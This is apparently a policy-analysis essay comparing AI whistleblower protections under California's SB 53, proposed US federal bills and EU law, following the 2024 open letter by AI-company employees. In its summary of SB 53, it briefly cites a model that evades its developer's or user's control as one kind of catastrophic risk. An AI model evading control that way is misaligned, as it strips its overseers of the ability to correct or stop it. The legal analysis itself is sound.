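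In August 2025 the two groups, which had disagreed about what OpenAI should do, joined in asking it to disclose more. *Not for Private Gain* organised a new open letter with a watchdog called The Midas Project and a coalition of more than 60 Californian charities, foundations and labour groups. Encode AI (2025) announced the letter, which more than 100 people and organisations signed, including Hinton, Russell, Marcus and Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director. OpenAI had by then said that its nonprofit would stay in control, and the signatories asked seven questions about what that meant, such as whether the limits on investors' profits would survive and who would be able to sell AGI. Both groups needed the answers, because nobody can work out a fair price without knowing about the profit limits, or judge whether a nonprofit is in control without knowing its powers.

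The older argument about extinction continued. On 21 April 2025, two days before *Not for Private Gain* became public, Bender devoted an episode of her podcast to *AI 2027*, a scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI that Kokotajlo had helped to write. In *AGI*, Bender and her co-host Alex Hanna (2025), a sociologist who had left Google to join Gebru's institute, called it an "elaborate science fiction scenario" built on "TESCREAL nonsense". TESCREAL is an acronym, which Gebru helped to coin, for a group of futurist beliefs that includes effective altruism. That same week, one of Bender's co-authors on *Stochastic Parrots* signed *Not for Private Gain* alongside Kokotajlo. A year later Senator Bernie Sanders, a long-standing critic of corporate power, held a panel on the existential threat of AI. In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) described it as the latest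 stop on his "descent into doomerism".

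## Laws and bills since 2024 compared with the letter

*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* made no requests of lawmakers, but they took up the subject. By December 2026, California and the European Union had laws in force that protect some AI whistleblowers. Congress had several proposals but had passed none. The American measures protect reports to officials and managers, while the European law also protects some people who go public.

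### From the letter to the first bills

On 8 August 2024 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan wrote to Sam Altman about OpenAI's treatment of whistleblowers. Warren and Trahan cited the open letter, the exit agreements and the complaint to the SEC, and concluded that "robust whistleblower protections are especially necessary in the AI sector". They asked how many reports OpenAI's new hotline had received, how many had reached the board, and whether the company had penalised anyone who used it. They also asked which document would prevail if the staff handbook, which now allowed reports to government agencies, conflicted with an employee's contract.

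They also mistook Daniel Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost confidence in OpenAI for a line from the open letter. Their footnote cites Kevin Roose's New York Times story, so they may have known the letter only from the newspaper.

Other members of Congress had written to Altman before them, including Senator Brian Schatz and four colleagues on 22 July and Senator Chuck Grassley on 1 August. On 17 September William Saunders, one of the letter's signatories, testified to a Senate subcommittee. He described lax security at OpenAI and asked for better protection for whistleblowers. Grassley was later the main sponsor of a bill to provide that protection, and Schatz and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, co-sponsored it.

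Before the letter was published, California was already considering SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024 to make developers of the largest models guard against disasters such as mass casualties. Its final version barred developers from stopping employees who wanted to tell the state about violations of the bill. Employees could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. The bill counted contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on risk as employees, and it required developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reports. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting to how it chose which models to regulate but not to its whistleblower clauses.

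### California's SB 53

Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, SB 53, exactly a year later, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, called it a "strategic shift" from the vetoed bill. According to an analysis for a California State Assembly committee, Anthropic supported SB 53, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet opposed it unless lawmakers amended it.

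California's SB 53 gives AI developers duties, and an employee can notice when a developer breaks them. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the full text. The strictest duties apply to a "large frontier developer", which has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and has annual revenue above $500 million. It must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

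The whistleblower section protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may make a report if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken one of its duties under the law, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

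"Catastrophic risk" has a narrow definition. The model must pose a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's or user's control. A model that was almost certain to kill 30 people would not qualify. A chatbot that gave a hundred people fatal medical advice over a year would not qualify either, because the deaths would not come from a single incident.

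A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. Few anonymous warnings were previously guaranteed to reach a board, but directors and officers must now see these reports at least every quarter, except for reports that accuse them.

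Under SB 53, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover her lawyers' fees. The burden of proof is as favourable to her as under California's general whistleblower statute. A court can also order temporary relief before the case ends, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten her colleagues. Such relief could help her more than compensation several years later. The law's $1 million penalties apply to breaches of the developers' own duties, not to retaliation.

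The main criticism of California's AI law concerns who qualifies for protection. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Earlier drafts had followed SB 1047 in covering contractors and unpaid advisers. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) welcomed the internal channel and the rule that companies must tell staff about their rights, but found the protections inadequate overall.

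SB 53 leaves California's general whistleblower statute in place for employees its own protections don't cover, so "illusion" is too harsh. A saleswoman who learns that her company has ignored its safety framework can report that to the attorney general, because it now violates state law. But if she learns of a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule, SB 53 does not protect her, although a safety tester may report it. A contractor may be unable to use either law.

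Nobody outside the state government yet knows how often employees use these rights. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about their reports every year, starting in January 2027.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors, regardless of their role or the company's size. They could report any violation of federal law connected with AI, such as a hiring tool that broke federal discrimination law. They could also report a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The Institute for Law & AI considers this second category the bill's most important feature, because employees would not have to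 identify a broken law.

The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. Leopold Aschenbrenner's memo about OpenAI's weak security would have fit this category almost perfectly, as would the flaws that Saunders described to the Senate.

Under the bill, employees could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general or any member of Congress. They could also tell a supervisor or a colleague with power to act. The bill does not protect disclosures to the press or to independent experts, and it does not require companies to set up a reporting channel.

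An employee who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department had not decided the case within 180 days, she could ask a federal court for a jury trial. She could win her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Her employer could not make her give up these rights in a contract or force her into arbitration first.

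The bill has attracted broad support but made little progress. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reported that 22 groups had urged the chair of the committee responsible for the bill to back it. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. They say the amendment extends protection to contractors, though the 2025 bill already covers independent contractors.

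In early December 2026 Congress was still working on the defence bill, and there was no public sign that the amendment was in the final text. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### The draft Great American AI Act

Trahan returned to the subject in June 2026 with Representative Jay Obernolte, who had introduced the House version of Grassley's bill. Their discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, copies much of that bill's whistleblower section, including who can receive reports and what remedies whistleblowers have. But it defines an "AI violation" only as a breach of federal law, omitting the bill's clause on danger and its category of security lapses.

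The draft may still cover dangers through another provision. It also protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law that protects federal employees, one of which covers gross mismanagement and substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. If a court decided that the draft extended both paragraphs to private companies, the protection would be broader than in Grassley's bill. But the paragraphs were written for government staff, and a company would argue that they still apply only to them. An employee deciding whether to report a danger should not have to settle that question first.

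The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would also restrict state AI laws for three years. Depending on the final wording, Congress could override some of the SB 53 duties whose violation Californian employees can now report.

In July Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their framework as the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to undergo independent audits. Their announcement, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), lists audits, incident reports and risk frameworks but does not mention whistleblowers. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, pressed for a committee vote in September. The bill does not appear to have left committee since.

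The White House has relied on voluntary promises instead. In September 2026, OpenAI's president signed the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which President Trump described as "morally binding", according to Koch and his co-authors. An employee could not sue over a breach of it.

### European law

The European Union's general whistleblower law, the Whistleblower Directive of 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas. The AI Act added AI to those areas from 2 August 2026. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, so the details vary by country.

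The directive covers far more people than any of the American texts. It protects employees, former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, shareholders, unpaid trainees and people who work for a company's suppliers. To qualify for protection, they need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true and concerns a breach.

A danger alone does not count as a breach, but the AI Act makes it illegal to neglect many dangers. The developer of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk" must evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, and assess and reduce the risks. These include large-scale harm to public health, safety or fundamental rights, so the law covers some of the concerns of AI ethics as well as AI safety. An employee who thinks the company has ignored such a risk can therefore often report it as a breach.

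Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the person what they have done about it within three months. An employee may also go straight to a public authority. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it anonymously, answer follow-up questions and check the office's progress. The AI Act's own whistleblower protection was not in force for the tool's first eight months, so someone who used it then might have had no legal protection.

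The directive also protects some disclosures to the public. An employee is protected if she has reported to a public authority, with or without telling her company first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. The authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases. She may go public at once if she has reasonable grounds to believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that reporting to the authority would put her at risk of retaliation or be unlikely to get the breach dealt with. If she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, the company cannot hold her liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

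If an employee suffers harm at work after reporting, the court presumes it was retaliation and the employer must justify it. Member states must provide remedies, including temporary relief, and must penalize retaliation. An employee cannot sign these rights away.

### The four demands

None of these measures enacts the letter as written, so the table shows how much of each demand each one would meet. The June 2026 defence bill amendment is grouped with Grassley's bill because their protections are nearly identical.

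| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act and defence bill amendment | Draft Great American AI Act | EU directive and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Not enacted | Discussion draft | In force for AI since August 2026 |
| First demand: no agreements against criticism | Partly. Contracts may not block protected reports, but may restrict public criticism. | Partly. Contracts may not remove the right to report. | Partly, as in Grassley's bill | Partly. Contracts may not block protected reports or protected public disclosures. |
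| Second demand: anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Partly. Anonymous internal channel at large developers, with reports to directors, and a state hotline. | No required channel. Reports to regulators have protection. | No required channel. Reports to regulators have protection. | Partly. Internal channels and the AI Office's anonymous tool. |
| Third demand: a culture of open criticism | No | No | No | Only for public disclosures that meet the directive's conditions |
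| Fourth demand: confidential information to the public when other processes fail | No | No | No | Largely, if the information reveals a breach of EU law |

None of the laws covered here gives an independent expert organisation the role the signatories wanted. They also don't create the open culture described in the third demand, which a legislature could hardly require of a company.

The directive is very close to the fourth demand, which Joshua Achiam had dismissed as crazy. It avoids the letter's vaguest terms by requiring a breach of law instead of a "risk-related concern" and by setting deadlines that help decide when a process has failed. EU countries have had such laws for several years in areas such as product safety and finance, and companies there still keep trade secrets. This shows that the idea is not absurd, though not that the rule will work as well for AI, where a single published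 method might be dangerous.

### The cut-short safety test again

In June 2024, the engineer whose San Francisco company promised six weeks of biological tests but stopped after ten days had almost no legal protection, because breaking the promise probably violated no law. Under SB 53, stopping early would violate state law if the company is a large frontier developer and made the promise in its published framework. The engineer tests models for dangerous knowledge, so she is almost certainly a covered employee. She could then tell her manager, use the anonymous channel or write to the attorney general, and the company could not lawfully fire her for it.

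She would be reporting a breach, so she would not have to show that the model could kill more than 50 people. That threshold applies only to reports of danger. The company's silence about the tests might be a second breach, because it had to publish a summary of its assessments when it released the model.

Small changes in the facts would leave her much worse off. If the company had made its promise in a blog post, or its framework said only that tests "normally" last six weeks, she might have no breach to report. A company with revenue of $400 million would have no duty under SB 53 to follow a framework. She could then rely only on the danger clause, and she does not know whether the model is dangerous. Bullock and Arnold warned about this weakness before SB 53 passed. The law does at least require a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework.

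Grassley's bill would help her less than SB 53 in this case. Breaking California's law does not violate federal law, so she would have to point to a substantial and specific danger. If the first ten days of tests had shown that the model gave useful advice on growing a virus, she would have a strong claim, no matter where the company had made its promise. Without such results, she would have evidence of poor testing but not of danger. The draft Great American AI Act might protect her if its safety duties made the broken promise a federal violation, or if a court let her report gross mismanagement.

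If she worked in the company's Paris office instead, she could argue under European law that ten days fell short of a state-of-the-art evaluation, although the law does not set the length of a biological test. Her argument would be stronger if the company had told the AI Office to expect six weeks. She could report directly to the AI Office. If it took no appropriate action within the time limit, she could give the story to a newspaper, including the confidential fact that the test lasted ten days, which no American measure would let her do.

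Her colleague in San Francisco could send the same report through the AI Office's tool, but would probably gain little protection from it, because French employment law does not usually stop a Californian company from dismissing someone in California. Most people at the leading American companies are in the same position as this colleague, so the law that comes closest to the letter's demands protects relatively few of the employees the letter was mainly about.

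### How serious must a danger be?

Two of these measures protect reports of danger when nobody has broken a law, but they set very different thresholds. SB 53 requires a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. Grassley's bill requires only a "substantial and specific" danger.

Supporters of a high threshold can argue that it keeps weak claims out. Almost any AI product may harm somebody, so with a low threshold, an employee who expects to be dismissed for poor work could report a minor danger and then call her dismissal retaliation. Even if she lost, the company would have spent a lot on lawyers, and the officials who read her report would have had less time for serious ones. Companies might also tell fewer employees about safety problems, as Achiam feared they would if staff could leak.

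Sayidali and colleagues prefer the federal standard because they think it suits the uncertainty of AI risks. An employee may know that a model can break into hospital computers without being able to estimate how many patients would die. SB 53 requires only reasonable cause, so she doesn't have to prove the number, but she and her lawyer still have to consider it before she reports. The wording in Grassley's bill comes from the law on federal employees, which courts have had decades to interpret.

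The fear of leaks is a weak reason for the higher threshold. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill protects anyone who gives information to the public, and SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law. Limiting who may receive a report protects secrets much better than requiring that more people be in danger. Weak claims are a more serious worry, but a court can deal with many of them by asking whether the employee's belief was reasonable. Lawmakers who want both safeguards could set a low threshold for confidential reports to officials and a higher one for disclosures to the public.

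### What advocates still want

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) want Congress to pass the federal bill and think it already meets most of the requirements for a strong law, but their paper, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, also gives the most detailed list of the bill's gaps. Their first proposal is to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which require an employee to show both that there is a danger and that the company has responded badly to it. They warn that the company could cite any response, "however cosmetic", as a defence. For example, a company that had promised to form a committee might argue that its employee had nothing to report.

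Gitau and colleagues also want to protect people who work for outside evaluators. A researcher at an organisation such as METR may discover that a developer has hidden bad test results, but she is not the developer's employee or contractor. The developer cannot dismiss her, but it might stop cooperating with her employer or press her employer to take her off the project. Gitau and colleagues cite the early history of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a warning. The Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 whistleblower cases under the act, many because the person worked for a subsidiary instead of the listed company. Congress later had to amend the act.

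Several of the proposals concern the pressures that made the letter necessary. The bill forbids employers to discriminate against former employees over the terms of "post-employment". This should cover cancelling vested equity, though the bill does not mention equity. Courts have not settled what happens to unvested equity, which for a senior researcher may be worth far more than double her lost salary. The bill also does not address immigration. An employee on a work visa who loses her job may have to leave the country long before the Department of Labor decides her case.

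The bill makes a confidentiality agreement unenforceable against a protected report, but does not stop a company from asking employees to sign one that seems to prohibit such reports. An employee who doesn't know the law may obey the agreement anyway. Gitau and colleagues propose copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which makes the deterrent itself illegal. They also propose fining organisations up to 1 per cent of their worldwide revenue for each violation, which would be as much as $200 million for a company with revenue of $20 billion.

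Finally, they would protect public disclosures when internal or external reporting has failed or would be futile, or when a danger is serious and imminent. This proposal is close to both the European rule and the letter's fourth demand, but it is probably the least likely to pass. Grassley's bill has sponsors from both parties partly because other industries have already accepted most of what it requires. A right to publish company secrets could weaken that support.

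### Did the letter lead to these laws?

The European law predates the letter. The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, and its governments gave final approval to the AI Act in May 2024, two weeks before the letter came out.

SB 1047's whistleblower clauses also predate the letter, as they were in the bill when the state Senate passed it in May 2024. SB 53 took over much of their content, so California might have protected AI whistleblowers even if the thirteen signatories had not published the letter. Some evidence suggests that they helped, however. SB 53's findings mention *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which cites the letter. In *How California's New AI Law Protects Whistleblowers*, Booth (2025) presented the protections as a response to concerns from employees at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A citation and a journalist's account show that people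 involved in the debate knew about the letter, but not that lawmakers would have voted differently without it.

The case that the open letter had influence is stronger for Congress. Warren and Trahan named it among their reasons for asking whether Congress should intervene, and Trahan later helped to write a draft law with a whistleblower section. The senators behind the 2025 bill put more emphasis on OpenAI's contracts. The Office of Sen. Chuck Grassley's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* cites as background his 2024 letter to Altman about restrictive agreements. Vox had exposed those agreements before the open letter, and OpenAI insiders complained to the SEC about them afterwards. The Vox report, the open letter and the SEC complaint probably all influenced Congress, but nobody can say how much of the effect was due to the open letter.

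Coons also had a motive that predated the letter. He said he had "long been concerned" that technology companies knew much more than regulators about the risks of their products (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025), and the letter makes the same complaint about AI companies. He had already sponsored a bill to give outside researchers access to information from online platforms.

The American texts also suggest that lawmakers were responding to a problem raised by OpenAI's employees but took their solution from elsewhere. Grassley's bill takes its test for danger from the law on federal employees and its procedure from a law on aviation safety. If he and his colleagues had modelled it on the letter, they would probably have given some role to an independent expert organisation or to the public, but the bill gives neither one a role.
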